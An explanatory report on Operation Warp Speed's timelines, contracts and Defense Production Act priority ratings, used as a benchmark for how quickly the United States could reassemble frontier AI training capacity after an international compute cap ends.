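# Operation Warp Speed as a benchmark for how fast the United States could rebuild frontier AI training capacity

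## What was Operation Warp Speed, and why compare AI mobilization with it?

Operation Warp Speed was the United States government's program to speed up the development, manufacture and delivery of COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. President Trump announced it on 15 May 2020 as a joint undertaking of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense. The goal, according to the HHS fact sheet *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, was to deliver 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. A new vaccine typically takes about ten years or longer to develop, according to *COVID-19* (2020), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. But two vaccines had emergency authorization by December 2020, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus.

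That record makes the program a tempting benchmark for other industrial emergencies, including hypothetical ones. Suppose the major powers had agreed to limit the computing power used for artificial intelligence, the agreement then ended, and the United States openly set out to train the most advanced systems again. How quickly could it get the necessary chips, buildings and power back into use, and would the tools used in 2020 speed this up?

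### Who ran the program and what it cost

The secretaries of health and defense co-chaired the program's executive board. Below them were the chief adviser, Moncef Slaoui, and the chief operating officer, General Gustave Perna. Slaoui was a vaccine researcher who had run the vaccines business at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, and Perna came from the command that supplies the US Army. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) describes Slaoui's job as technical advice on developing and making vaccines, and Perna's as logistics, supply chains, production and delivery. The departments divided the work similarly, with HHS leading the science and the military taking on much of the contracting and supply work. The military also placed officials inside vaccine factories to help with shortages.

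The program's officials narrowed more than 100 vaccine candidates already in development to 14 promising ones and ended up backing six. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a candidate needed good early data, a realistic chance of entering large trials between July and November 2020, and a manufacturing method that could reliably yield more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. The six used three different technologies so that one scientific failure would not end the whole effort. Three of the six had not received US authorization by January 2022.

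Published figures for the cost differ by billions of dollars, mostly because they measure different things. An agency "obligates" money when it signs a contract that legally commits it to pay. The contract may also include options to buy more later at agreed terms. In mid-October 2020, GAO counted at least $10 billion in obligations to the six vaccine companies. It put the potential value of the same awards at at least $18 billion if every contract were finalized and the government exercised every option. That ceiling is often reported as the program's budget. By 31 December 2020, obligations to the six companies had reached about $13 billion. GAO's *The Funding* divides this sum into development awards, mostly made from March to June, and awards for manufacturing or first doses, mostly made from July to October. Treatments based on laboratory-made antibodies accounted for almost $2 billion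 more.

HHS reported that by the end of October 2020 it had obligated about $13.3 billion for vaccines but paid out only about $1.3 billion. The program could therefore get companies working well before it paid out most of the money, although some of the gap may be bills that had not yet arrived. HHS's tally appears to be broader than GAO's count of company awards, so the two do not match by date.

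The program's end date also depends on what one counts. The Biden administration dropped the name early in 2021, and in April the two departments renamed the partnership the Countermeasures Acceleration Group, which dissolved on 31 December 2021. The program missed its original production timetable, with companies having released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021. It later comfortably passed the planned total, and by September the government had acquired more than 673 million doses. GAO found that obligations had also grown, to at least $29.8 billion by 30 September 2021. The $13 billion figure is a better measure of what the first year's speed cost, since the larger sum includes later purchases.

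### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 early in the Korean War, gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. Three of its original seven titles remain in force. Congress long ago let the other four lapse, including those on seizing property and controlling wages and prices. Title I lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' by attaching a priority rating to a contract, and allocate scarce materials. Title III lets it pay for new domestic production through grants, loans, purchases and promises to purchase. Title VII contains the general provisions, covering definitions, powers to collect information from companies, and legal protection for competitors who cooperate under a government-approved agreement. It defines "national defense" broadly enough to include emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure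 as well as weapons, which is why the government could use the law for vaccine filters.

Both departments used the Defense Production Act to give priority ratings to their contracts with the six vaccine companies. Officials who worked on those contracts told GAO that the act had been instrumental in getting doses quickly, but a Defense Department handbook for the program's staff called it "not a miracle solution". About $8.8 billion of the $13 billion went out through "other transaction agreements", a flexible kind of contract that is separate from the act and exempt from most federal procurement rules. People who speak of using the Defense Production Act "as in Operation Warp Speed" often credit it with results that also depended on other laws.

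### How a vaccine gets from candidate to vial

Vaccine development begins with research to find a target, which for COVID-19 was the spike protein on the surface of the virus, and a candidate vaccine that might teach the immune system to recognize it. Researchers then test the candidate in cells and animals. Phase 1 trials check safety, usually in fewer than 100 people. Phase 2 trials look at dosage and immune response in dozens to hundreds of people. Phase 3 trials enroll thousands, or up to 60,000 for one COVID-19 candidate, to measure whether the vaccine prevents disease. The company then normally applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a license. In a declared emergency, the FDA can instead grant an emergency use authorization, which is temporary and requires less certainty about effectiveness.

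Making the vaccine involves a separate series of steps. A plant first produces the drug substance, the active ingredient in bulk. For the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, this was messenger RNA, a molecule carrying the instructions for the spike protein. The manufacturer then encloses the RNA in tiny particles of fat so that it can enter human cells. The next stage, "fill-finish", puts the bulk vaccine into sterile vials and seals them. It needs specialized plants, which were scarce in the United States even before the pandemic. The vaccine is then shipped and injected. Pfizer's vaccine also needed long-term storage at between −80 and −60 °C. A shortage of glass vials, syringes or freezers can delay a vaccine just as a failed trial can, so the government signed separate contracts for vials and syringes.

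Companies normally run these stages largely one after another. Two companies told GAO that they do so partly because each stage costs more than the one before, and its results help show whether the next is worth paying for. Few firms would build a production line for a vaccine that may fail its trial. HHS said the program ran the steps at the same time instead of dropping any, which raised "the financial risk, but not the product risk".

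Three industrial tools supported this. Under manufacturing at risk, companies built capacity and produced doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, usually with the government bearing much of the potential loss. Under advance purchase commitments, the government promised to buy a set quantity on set terms before the product was ready. Priority ratings put the program's orders ahead of others for scarce supplies. Support varied by company. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) lists Pfizer, whose vaccine was the first authorized, as participating only by selling doses to the federal government, whereas Moderna also received development funding.

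### Why the speed of resuming matters to a cap on AI computing

A frontier training run is the computation that produces an AI model at the leading edge of capability. Software feeds very large amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, step by step, until its outputs improve. The work takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialized chips or more, and since the chips must constantly exchange results, they need fast networks between them. The size of a run follows from simple multiplication:

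total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running

As an illustration, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would complete about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations if they ran at 40 percent of their peak for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Half as many chips could do the same work in about 200 days if the networks and software worked equally well. A country that has recovered only part of its hardware would therefore take longer, but it might still be able to do the same training.

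A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power used to train AI models or held in one place. A limit on the size of training runs might leave whole data centers standing and busy with other work, while a limit on hardware could force owners to scatter their chips or give them up. Frontier training capacity is everything a leading training run needs, including chips, networks, buildings, power, software and staff. Reassembly is the work of bringing that capacity back into use after a cap has idled, dispersed or removed it. How long reassembly takes depends heavily on the starting state, meaning how much of that capacity still exists when the work begins.

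The length of that interval affects whether countries would keep to a cap at all. Arms control has a similar idea in "breakout time", the time a state would need to produce the material for a nuclear weapon once it decided to. Imagine that country A openly resumes, and that country B notices and starts its own reassembly after a delay. A's lead is then

lead = B's delay + B's reassembly time − A's reassembly time

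If countries A and B both need 12 months to rebuild and B reacts within a month, A gains only a one-month lead, which is little reason to break an agreement. If A needs 4 months and B needs 16, with the same delay, A gains 13. The difference between the two countries may therefore matter more than the speed of either. The absolute length also matters, because a year of rebuilding leaves time to negotiate, threaten sanctions or strike a new bargain before anyone finishes. If both countries need only two weeks, a single bad crisis could end the cap.

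Slow reassembly may not always be better for a cap. A government that trusts its ability to rebuild gives up less by signing, because it can recover if others cheat, and the prospect of its return may discourage them from cheating. But the same ability worries its partners, so an American capacity to rebuild in a few months could make Washington more willing to join and Beijing less so. A wrong estimate of rebuilding time is also dangerous. Officials who expected a six-month recovery based on the vaccine program, and then faced a two-year one, would have signed or left the agreement on a false premise.

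The comparison makes most sense if the United States resumes frontier AI training openly. A government trying to break a cap in secret could make little use of large public contracts or priority ratings that pass from supplier to supplier, because both are hard to hide.

### When a tool carries over

Operation Warp Speed is a good starting point because it is recent, relied on private companies for nearly all the production, and used legal powers and contracts that could in principle apply to data centers. This doesn't establish that those tools would save time there, since each would help only if it removed the delay that limits how fast training capacity can be rebuilt.

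What binds is a matter of the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps in a project, which sets the earliest date at which the whole can finish. Say that a vaccine trial takes ten months and a factory takes eight. Building the factory after the trial gives eighteen months in all, and building it during the trial gives ten. Once the two run side by side, a heroic effort to finish the factory in four months saves nothing, because everyone is still waiting for the trial. The same arithmetic would apply to a data center whose chips could arrive in six months and whose grid connection took eighteen. Putting the chip order at the front of the queue would get the chips to the site sooner, where they would wait for electricity. (All these durations are invented; real lead times are a separate matter.)

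The vaccine program faced some delays that the government could shorten and others that it could not. Staff at one manufacturing site told GAO that they waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that, before the pandemic, had typically been ready to ship within a week. A priority rating can shorten that kind of delay. But the first two authorizations relied on trials that had followed participants for about two months to watch for adverse events, and more spending could not have shortened that follow-up.

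The program's master schedule is little help in finding which step determined when the vaccines were ready. When GAO examined the version in use in mid-2021, about 41 percent of the unfinished activities lacked a logical link to other activities, and the auditors could not confirm a valid critical path. According to the schedule, one phase 3 trial could have started 667 days late without delaying the vaccine. That version dates from after the first vaccines were in use, so it does not prove that managers in 2020 knew as little about what was causing delays. Still, its flaws mean that the best evidence for what held the vaccines up is the dates on which each step began and ended.

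## How long did each step take?

The FDA authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine 335 days after Chinese authorities shared the genome of the virus. Manufacturers took roughly another 100 days to release 200 million doses. The main delay was human trials until December 2020 and manufacturing after that.

### The dates

The normal length of each step is harder to establish than the 2020 dates. Vaccines typically take 10 to 15 years to develop, including 18 to 30 months of work in cells and animals, according to the review *COVID-19 vaccines*. The Department of Defense's chart *Operation Warp Speed Accelerated Vaccine Process* gives a typical total of only 73 months, which program officials planned to cut to 14. The mumps vaccine, the previous record holder, took four years, according to Morello and Doherty (2020) in *What You Need to Know About Covid-19 Vaccine Trials*. The first COVID-19 vaccine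 was between 4 and 16 times as fast, depending on which baseline one uses.

The table uses a narrower baseline for each step where one exists. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* gives a median of 7.3 years for human trials as a whole, based on infectious-disease drugs and vaccines registered with the European Medicines Agency. The Ebola comparison, from General Perna's Senate testimony in *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response* (Perna, 2021), is with another emergency effort. The baseline for regulatory review is the FDA's median for the 21 new vaccines it approved between 2010 and 2020, from *Comparison of COVID-19 Vaccine Approvals at the US Food and Drug Administration*. Where a date gives only the month, the range of days covers the whole month.

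| Date | Event | Days after genome | Length of step | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Jan 2020 | China shares the viral genome | 0 | | |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 | 65 days | 18–30 months |
| 30 March | HHS announces funding for Johnson & Johnson | 79 | | |
| 15 May | Operation Warp Speed announced | 125 | | |
| July | First two phase 3 trials begin | 172–202 | 107–137 days from first volunteer | 12 months for Ebola vaccines |
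| November | Pfizer and Moderna announce efficacy above 90% | 295–324 | 230–259 days from first volunteer | 7.3 years for all human trials |
| 20 Nov | Pfizer applies for authorization | 314 | 112–142 days from start of phase 3 | At least 6 months for safety follow-up alone |
| 11 Dec | FDA authorizes Pfizer's vaccine | 335 | 21 days from application | 12 months, for a full license |
| 14 Dec | First shots | 338 | 3 days from authorization | |
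| 18 Dec | FDA authorizes Moderna's vaccine | 342 | | |
| 31 Jan 2021 | 63.7 million doses released | 386 | 51 days from first authorization | |
| Late Feb | About 100 million released (estimate) | About 410 | About 75 days from first authorization | |
| 27 Feb | FDA authorizes Johnson & Johnson's vaccine | 413 | 158 days from start of its phase 3 | |
| About 21 March | About 200 million released (estimate) | About 435 | About 100 days from first authorization | |

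The two estimates are calculated backward from GAO's figures of 226 million doses released by 29 March 2021 and an average of 24 million a week since 22 February. *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown 2022) also puts the first 100 million in February, using a different data set. A "released" dose has passed quality checks and can ship, but may not have been given to anyone. Health workers had reported giving 147.8 million shots by 27 March.

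### How developers shortened the trials

Moderna and the National Institutes of Health finalized the sequence of their vaccine on 13 January, two days after the virus's genome came out. The first volunteer received the vaccine 63 days later, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. This was possible partly because none of the program's three technologies required researchers to grow the virus.

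These technologies are called platforms because developers can reuse the same production method for different vaccines. All six companies told GAO that earlier work on their platforms supported steps they would normally repeat for each vaccine. One company already had more than ten animal toxicology studies on its platform and decided it didn't need new ones for COVID-19 before proceeding. In June 2020 the FDA published guidance that let companies use earlier platform work where doing so was legally and scientifically acceptable. At least half of the companies started human trials before finishing certain animal studies, either relying on platform data or running the animal studies at the same time.

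Companies also overlapped the phases of their human trials. All six that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before their phase 1 trials ended, though each first collected safety and immune-response data from a small group. Much of the time saved came from shortening the gaps between trials. Officials at one company said they might normally take six months to review phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but this time they took three weeks.

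Some shortcuts had drawbacks. One company skipped the search for the lowest effective dose and chose a dose that people tolerated and that had the best chance of working, accepting that each shot might contain more vaccine than necessary. Since a larger dose uses more of the bulk product, the company may have saved time in the trial but produced fewer doses later.

Phase 3 also needed laboratories, trial sites and tens of thousands of volunteers. Federal researchers conceived a shared trial network in April 2020, and it joined the program in May. The network drew on existing resources and used common protocols, according to *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure to Conduct Phase 3 COVID-19*. Perna testified that companies, with heavy upfront federal investment, prepared their phase 3 sites while they applied to begin phase 1. That account can't apply to Moderna, whose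 phase 1 trial began two months before the program and a month before its first federal award under the effort.

### Waiting for infections

A phase 3 trial compares infections among vaccinated volunteers with infections among those who received a placebo. An independent board looks at the numbers at points fixed in advance. The measure is

efficacy = 1 − (infection rate in the vaccine group ÷ infection rate in the placebo group)

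With two groups of equal size, 10 cases among the vaccinated and 200 in the placebo group would mean 95 percent efficacy. The FDA wanted at least 50 percent, and at least 30,000 participants. But the board can't calculate anything useful until enough people have fallen ill, and the speed of that depends on the epidemic:

placebo cases = people on placebo × monthly risk of infection × months

The vaccine trials got their cases quickly because the virus kept spreading widely. As an invented example, suppose a trial needs 150 cases among 15,000 people who receive a placebo. If 1 percent of them catch the disease each month, the trial reaches 150 cases in one month, but at 0.1 percent it takes ten. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* recounts that in early 2020 some experts worried that control of the virus or slow recruitment would delay testing.

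The program could influence the other terms in the formula. It backed trials of 30,000 to 50,000 people and used daily disease forecasts to help choose sites where infections were likely. In March 2020, the researchers Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith went further and proposed replacing phase 3 with a challenge trial, which deliberately exposes vaccinated volunteers to the virus. They expected this to save months, but the first authorizations relied on conventional trials.

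Safety follow-up took about two months, and more infections could not shorten it. Pfizer's two doses were 21 days apart, so dosing and follow-up together took up roughly 80 of the 112 to 142 days between the start of phase 3 and Pfizer's application for a typical participant.

Applications for a full license typically include at least six months of safety data, but according to the FDA, most adverse events appear within about six weeks of vaccination, so the shorter follow-up probably missed few common problems. A trial of the same size was unlikely to reveal very rare ones even with longer follow-up. In April 2021, federal agencies recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six reported cases of a severe type of blood clot. By late March, distributors had shipped nearly 5 million doses of it, more than a hundred times the number of people in a typical phase 3 trial.

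### A 21-day review

The FDA took 21 days to authorize Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use, compared with a usual 12 months. This comparison somewhat overstates how much faster the emergency process was, because the 12 months is for a full license. Pfizer's vaccine received its full license in August 2021, about eight months after people started receiving it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

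A longer review can still finish sooner if it starts earlier. Britain authorized the same vaccine on 2 December after a 62-day review, and Canada on 9 December after 90 days, according to *A scoping review of authorisation pathway for COVID-19 vaccines among selected countries*. Both reviews took longer than the FDA's but finished earlier because the regulators accepted Pfizer's first submission before the phase 3 results existed. Starting the American review the same way might have saved up to nine days.

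### The missed dose goal

Officials stated the dose goal in several ways. HHS aimed for the first doses to arrive by January 2021, but the Department of Defense chart called for delivery of all 300 million by 1 January. That date conflicted with the chart's own 14-month schedule, which would end in March if counted from the release of the genome. By late August 2020, Slaoui and his colleague M. Hepburn put the goal at 300 million doses in the first half of 2021, in an article excerpted in Guts and Growth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*. Perna later described the objective as tens of millions of doses by the end of 2020 and enough supply by mid-2021 to vaccinate 300 million people, which would take about 600 million doses with two-dose vaccines.

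The program fell far short of the January version of its target, which was 300 million doses. Perna counted just over 20 million doses delivered by the end of 2020, or about 7 percent of the target. The 63.7 million doses released by 31 January were 21 percent of the target and about 32 percent of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna had contracted to provide by 31 March.

To meet the March deadline, the two companies had to average about 16 million doses a week for the next two months, twice their rate so far. They probably met it, since weekly releases averaged 8 million until mid-February and 24 million between 22 February and 29 March. The 29 March total of 226 million includes some of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, but apparently too little to account for the margin over the target. At 24 million doses a week, the 300 millionth dose would have come around 20 April, about 110 days after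 the date on the chart.

Part of the shortfall came from manufacturing. One company representative told GAO that vaccine plants generally increase output in stages, and shortages of materials and skilled staff slowed them further. The trials also contributed to the shortfall. The program had counted on several vaccines to reach its total, but only two had authorization in January. Manufacturers were already producing doses of other candidates but could not release them until the FDA authorized them.

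### What set the pace in each quarter

The critical path has to be inferred from these dates, and it depends on the endpoint, because the steps leading to the first shot were different from those leading to 200 million doses.

In the first quarter of 2020, the limiting step was starting human trials of a vaccine. Moderna did so on 16 March, before HHS had announced any of the vaccine awards that later became part of Operation Warp Speed. In the second quarter, the limiting step was getting early human data, because no company could responsibly give a vaccine to 30,000 people before seeing how a few dozen reacted to it. Operation Warp Speed began halfway through that quarter.

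From July to September, enrollment and dosing in phase 3 set the date of the first shot, so any delay in them delayed it too. Dinerstein's *Every Picture Tells a Story* quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol, who attributed Moderna's second place, despite its head start, to a request that it slow enrollment. This is one commentator's account, but the mechanism is plausible. In the fourth quarter, the first shot had to wait for enough infections among trial participants and two months of follow-up, then for the FDA's review. Doses were ready by then, so manufacturing was not delaying the first shot, and shipping began within 24 hours of each December authorization.

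Production became the limiting step in mid-December and remained so for most of the first quarter of 2021, except for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which was waiting for authorization until 27 February. As output tripled, getting doses to people mattered more. By 27 March, the government had distributed 180.6 million doses and health workers had reported using 147.8 million. The companies had released about 45 million more doses by 29 March than the government had distributed two days earlier. Shipping time and late reporting explained some of the gap, but local officials had complained since the start that they did not know how many doses would arrive or when. In February, bad weather delayed about 6 million doses, or three days of shipments.

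Manufacturing probably became the limiting step for mass supply much earlier, perhaps in the summer of 2020. If the trials had ended a month sooner, the first people would have received shots in November, from a smaller stock. The plants would still have needed until about March to make 200 million doses, unless the early result had led companies to expand faster.

### When to start the clock

The time Operation Warp Speed took varies by months depending on the starting date. The next table shows the time elapsed since the release of the virus's genome, the earliest vaccine agreement on HHS's list, and the program's announcement.

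| Days from | To first authorization | To first shot | To about 100 million doses | To about 200 million doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome, 11 Jan 2020 | 335 | 338 | About 410 | About 435 |
| First federal agreement, 30 March | 256 | 259 | About 330 | About 355 |
| Program announcement, 15 May | 210 | 213 | About 285 | About 310 |

Counting from a federal contract is the least reliable method, because it makes companies that signed late look faster. Authorization came 334 days after Johnson & Johnson's March agreement, 246 days after Moderna's agreement on 16 April, and at most 163 days after Pfizer's July agreement. These figures don't show that Pfizer was twice as fast as Johnson & Johnson, because Pfizer was entering phase 3 when it signed, whereas HHS dates Johnson & Johnson's first human trial to 24 July, almost four months after its agreement.

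Starting from the announcement has a similar flaw, since Moderna's vaccine had been in human testing for 60 days by then. The genome is the fairest starting point for the vaccine effort as a whole. In February 2020, Anthony Fauci, who directed the federal infectious-disease institute, forecast that a vaccine would take 12 to 18 months, and many people doubted him. The first authorization came 11 months after the genome, a month sooner than his lower figure, and bulk supply took a little over 14 months.

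For a comparison with AI computing, bulk supply is a better endpoint than first authorization. The first person vaccinated benefits at once, but the first few hundred chips of a planned 100,000 can do very little of a frontier training run. Using the seven months from the program's announcement to the first authorization as a precedent for rebuilding training capacity leaves out four months of work beforehand and more than three months of production afterward.

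## What did priority ratings do, and what did they fail to do?

Priority ratings could get a vaccine plant its materials sooner, but they could not enlarge the factories that made those materials. They also came fairly late. The first vaccine maker to receive one got it in September 2020, after phase 3 trials had begun, and Pfizer received one only after the FDA had authorized its vaccine.

### What a rating obliges a supplier to do

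The rules for medical goods are in part 101 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which HHS issued in 2015 and revised in 2024. The revised text, eCFR's *Health Resources Priorities and Allocations System (HRPAS)* (2024), matches Bown's account of the 2020 version on the main points. The Department of Commerce runs a parallel system for industrial goods, and Operation Warp Speed used both.

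A rated order must include a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count). A supplier that normally sells the item must accept the order if it can meet the date, even if it has already promised the goods to an unrated customer. If it cannot meet the date, it must refuse the order and offer the earliest date it can meet. The supplier has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, though the deadline can be as short as six hours for an emergency order.

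DX orders outrank DO orders, and both outrank unrated orders. A supplier must divert goods that it is already making for someone else or is about to ship if that is the only way to deliver a higher-ranked order on time. If it can fill every order on time, it need not change its schedule. DX ratings require cabinet-level approval, and according to Bown, only 13 Defense Department programs had one in 2018, including the Minuteman III nuclear missile and Air Force One. The vaccine contracts had DO ratings, so they outranked commercial orders but not one another. When two accepted DO orders conflict, the supplier must give priority to the one with the earlier required delivery date. If the dates are the same, it must give priority to the one it received first.

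The rating then passes down the supply chain, because a company with a rated contract must put the same rating on the orders it places to fill that contract, and its suppliers must do the same with theirs. Navy Captain Brian Durant, who led manufacturing for the program, trained companies to do this. In *Defense Production Act is shot in the arm for Warp Speed's mission*, from the military news service DVIDS, he describes following the chain as far as the maker of a custom screw for a machine in a vaccine plant. A company can use its rating only for what the government's order needs and only when it needs it. *Title I*, a guide from ASPR, the HHS office that administers the system, tells companies to order materials "just in time" and forbids stockpiling.

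Machinery is a partial exception, because a company needs separate permission to put a rating on an order for production equipment, and usually for items to expand a plant. Pfizer's December 2020 rating covered raw materials, consumables, repair parts and major assemblies. The Biden administration extended it to filling pumps and filtration units about six weeks later.

A supplier may not charge more or impose worse terms for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one. If it breaks another contract to comply, the law protects it from claims for damages. Willful violation is a crime, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large manufacturer, but the government can also ask a court to order compliance.

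Companies that cannot find a supplier, or whose rated orders conflict, can ask HHS for "special priorities assistance". Officials may locate another source or decide which order goes first. They can also issue a directive, which requires a company to do or stop doing something specific and outranks even DX orders. The company can't pass a directive on to its own suppliers unless the directive expressly allows it, which makes a directive harder to obey than a rated order when the company is short of materials.

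### When the vaccine makers received their ratings

The dates below come mainly from Bown's table of federal vaccine contracts. Most companies signed large-scale supply contracts weeks or months before they received a priority rating.

| Company | First contract for 100 million doses or more | DO rating | FDA authorization | Days from rating to authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | 11 Aug 2020 | 8 Sept 2020 | 18 Dec 2020 | 101 |
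| Novavax | 6 July 2020 | 10 Sept 2020 | None by end of 2021 | |
| Johnson & Johnson | 5 Aug 2020 | 21 Sept 2020 | 27 Feb 2021 | 159 |
| AstraZeneca | 28 Oct 2020 | 28 Oct 2020 | None by end of 2021 | |
| Pfizer | 21 July 2020 | 22 Dec 2020 | 11 Dec 2020 | −11 |
| Sanofi and GSK | 30 July 2020 | By 31 Dec 2020 | None by end of 2021 | |

Pfizer's own priority rating did not contribute to the first authorization or the first shots on 14 December. The company had refused to sign a rated contract in July, and its agreement paid it only for authorized doses. It later had trouble getting materials, and Bown suggests that this may have been because other vaccine makers had priority.

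Pfizer asked for a rating that autumn and did not get one, according to a New York Times account cited in FreightWaves' *US removes Defense Production Act ratings for some vaccines*. Officials reportedly worried that Pfizer's orders would compete with those of the other vaccine makers. In December the company cut its production targets, largely because of raw material shortages. So the ratings may have slowed the vaccine closest to authorization, although nobody has published an estimate of how many doses were lost.

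Published counts of rated contracts differ mostly because they cover different things. Officials told GAO that by December 2020 they had rated 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies. DVIDS also counts 18 since August, but its list includes makers of treatments, such as Eli Lilly and Regeneron, and suppliers such as the glassmaker Corning.

GAO's later table lists 26 ratings by the end of 2020, with 14 for vaccines and treatments and 12 for vaccine supplies such as vials and syringes. Three of these date from before July, which accounts for part of the gap between 18 and 26. The other five may be from July or from outside the program, but the published totals are not enough to confirm this. By September 2021 the two categories had grown to 17 and 20, the figures Bown uses. GAO counts six vaccine manufacturing contracts among them.

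### Who gets the bags first

Disposable reactor bags were among the scarcest supplies. These large plastic bags line the tanks in which many plants make bulk vaccine. Suppose a supplier can make 100 bags a month and receives four orders for 100 each. The first is from the maker of a cancer drug, the second from a vaccine plant in India, and the last two from American vaccine plants A and B. All four buyers want their bags immediately. The table shows the month in which each would have its full order.

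| Buyer, in order of receipt | No ratings | Ratings for A and B | No ratings, but a second production line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-drug maker | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Indian vaccine plant | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| American plant A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| American plant B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Average wait in months | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

With the ratings, A and B each wait two months less, and the other two buyers each wait two months more. The supplier makes 400 bags in four months with or without the ratings, and only the second production line shortens the average wait.

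If the government rated all four orders and they had the same required date, the supplier would fill them in the order it received them, and the queue would return to its original order. Something similar happened in the spring of 2020, when more than ten companies with ratings sought the same fabric for respirators and ventilators. HHS had to help them find other suppliers and other ways to make the fabric.

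Changing who gets bags first can still produce more vaccine from the same number of bags. If the cancer-drug maker has three months' stock and plant A is about to stop work, supplying A first yields more doses without depriving patients of their drugs. But if A is also waiting for filters, the bags will sit in its storeroom while the Indian plant stands idle. A rating doesn't distinguish between these cases, so someone has to know what each plant has, what it lacks and when it could use a delivery.

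### Colonels and majors

Much of this work fell to military officers. The head of MilliporeSigma, a large supplier of vaccine materials, said in January 2021 that his company was in nearly daily contact with "colonels and majors", as well as the drug companies and their contract manufacturers, about trade-offs over limited supply. The officers could start from a list of critical supplies that the vaccines had in common, which HHS specialists had worked on with all six vaccine companies.

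Durant called the ratings "head-of-the-line" privileges and said they helped the program manage scarce supplies, since the country had lacked the capacity to make vaccines on the required scale and schedule. Gregory Gillette, the program's senior counsel, said officials approved each rating only after considering its effects on other companies and products, and then managed it together with the company and its suppliers. He rejected the idea that a rating "magically runs itself". On his account, the program relied on both the ratings and staff who knew the supply chain.

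Bown doubts that this staff could have rationed materials very efficiently. The FDA decided independently which vaccines to authorize, so the officers could not know in advance which plants would produce usable doses. In hindsight, materials that went to the three companies still without American authorization at the end of 2021 would have done more good at Pfizer or Moderna, but the program backed several vaccines in case a trial failed.

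Officials also knew too little about some of the plants. Pfizer's unrated contract gave the government no right to place an official in its factories, and Bown thinks officials may not have known who Pfizer's suppliers were until December. They had even less information about plants in Europe and India.

### Did the ratings save time?

Most of the evidence that priority ratings helped comes from the companies that had them. Vaccine manufacturers told GAO that ratings helped them keep a steady flow of supplies, and most of the industry representatives it interviewed said that ratings sped up deliveries of critical materials, but this evidence doesn't show how many days were saved. These people knew their own supply chains well, but they also benefited from the ratings, and GAO cautions that its sample does not represent the industry.

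Manufacturers still faced long waits for supplies while priority ratings were in force. One plant told GAO that it was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for items that used to ship within one week, and it had trouble getting reactor bags, reagents and certain chemicals. In May 2021, a vice president of ABEC, which makes bioreactors and their bags, said that the company's lead time for bags was 16 to 18 weeks and that many customers reported waiting 10 to 12 months. The waits might have been longer without the ratings, but priority was not enough to restore normal delivery.

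The output of the two leading companies offers a rough check on how much ratings mattered. Moderna had its rating for more than three months before authorization, and Pfizer had none. Bown cites estimates that American plants had supplied about 55 million doses of Moderna's vaccine and 48 million of Pfizer's by the end of February 2021. The gap would probably have been wider if ratings had been decisive for every company.

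But the companies started from very different positions. Pfizer used its own factories and spent $150 million to make room for the vaccine by moving production of other medicines, partly to outside contractors. Priority probably helped Moderna much more, because it had never manufactured a commercial product and had to find room in other companies' plants, some of which were already full.

The government also helped with supplies without using ratings. Customs officials sped up shipments, and the State Department expedited visas for foreign technicians who could install and test equipment. Perna sent military-contracted planes to France, Germany and Belgium to collect specialized machines that would otherwise have spent weeks at sea, according to an HHS official whom Bown quotes. An American rating has no direct legal force over a factory in Germany, so for imported machinery the flights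 may have mattered more than the ratings. Separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other help would require records of individual orders.

### The eye drug that lost its place

The best-documented harm from priority ratings was to people with thyroid eye disease, which can cause bulging eyes, double vision and loss of sight. Tepezza, made by Horizon Therapeutics, was the only drug the FDA had approved for it. Catalent, a contract manufacturer that put drugs and vaccines into vials, had guaranteed Horizon production slots, but it was also filling vials for Moderna and Johnson & Johnson. On 17 December 2020, Horizon announced that Catalent had canceled its slots because the government had ordered Catalent to put COVID-19 vaccines first. Bloomberg's *Horizon Falls as U.S. Vaccine Production Crunch Hits Drug Supply* reported that Horizon's shares fell by as much as 10 percent that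 day.

About 2,000 patients may have gone without the drug for more than four months, according to CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption*. One of them, Vicki Grant, had received six of her eight doses when the supply stopped. By the end of March her vision was blurring again, and she had stopped driving on freeways. Horizon resumed supply in April 2021, after the FDA allowed it to make the drug on a larger scale.

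The system worked as designed. Horizon's order was unrated, so Catalent had to put rated orders first, and the law protected it from a claim for damages. Terry Smith, a physician who helped develop Tepezza, told CIDRAP that the disruption was not ideal but that its wisdom was understandable. He may well be right, since a few months without an eye drug is a small loss compared with the benefit of vaccinating millions of people earlier. But that comparison assumes that the slots yielded earlier doses, and it was unclear at the time which vaccine the slots had gone to, according to Fierce Pharma's *Horizon faces Tepezza disruptions as manufacturer Catalent tapped for Warp Speed*.

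Other displaced customers are harder to identify. Bown writes that the number of contracts suppliers broke because of the ratings is unknown. One of the rated vaccine makers warned GAO that the system could constrain supplies of other lifesaving products, such as the seasonal flu vaccine.

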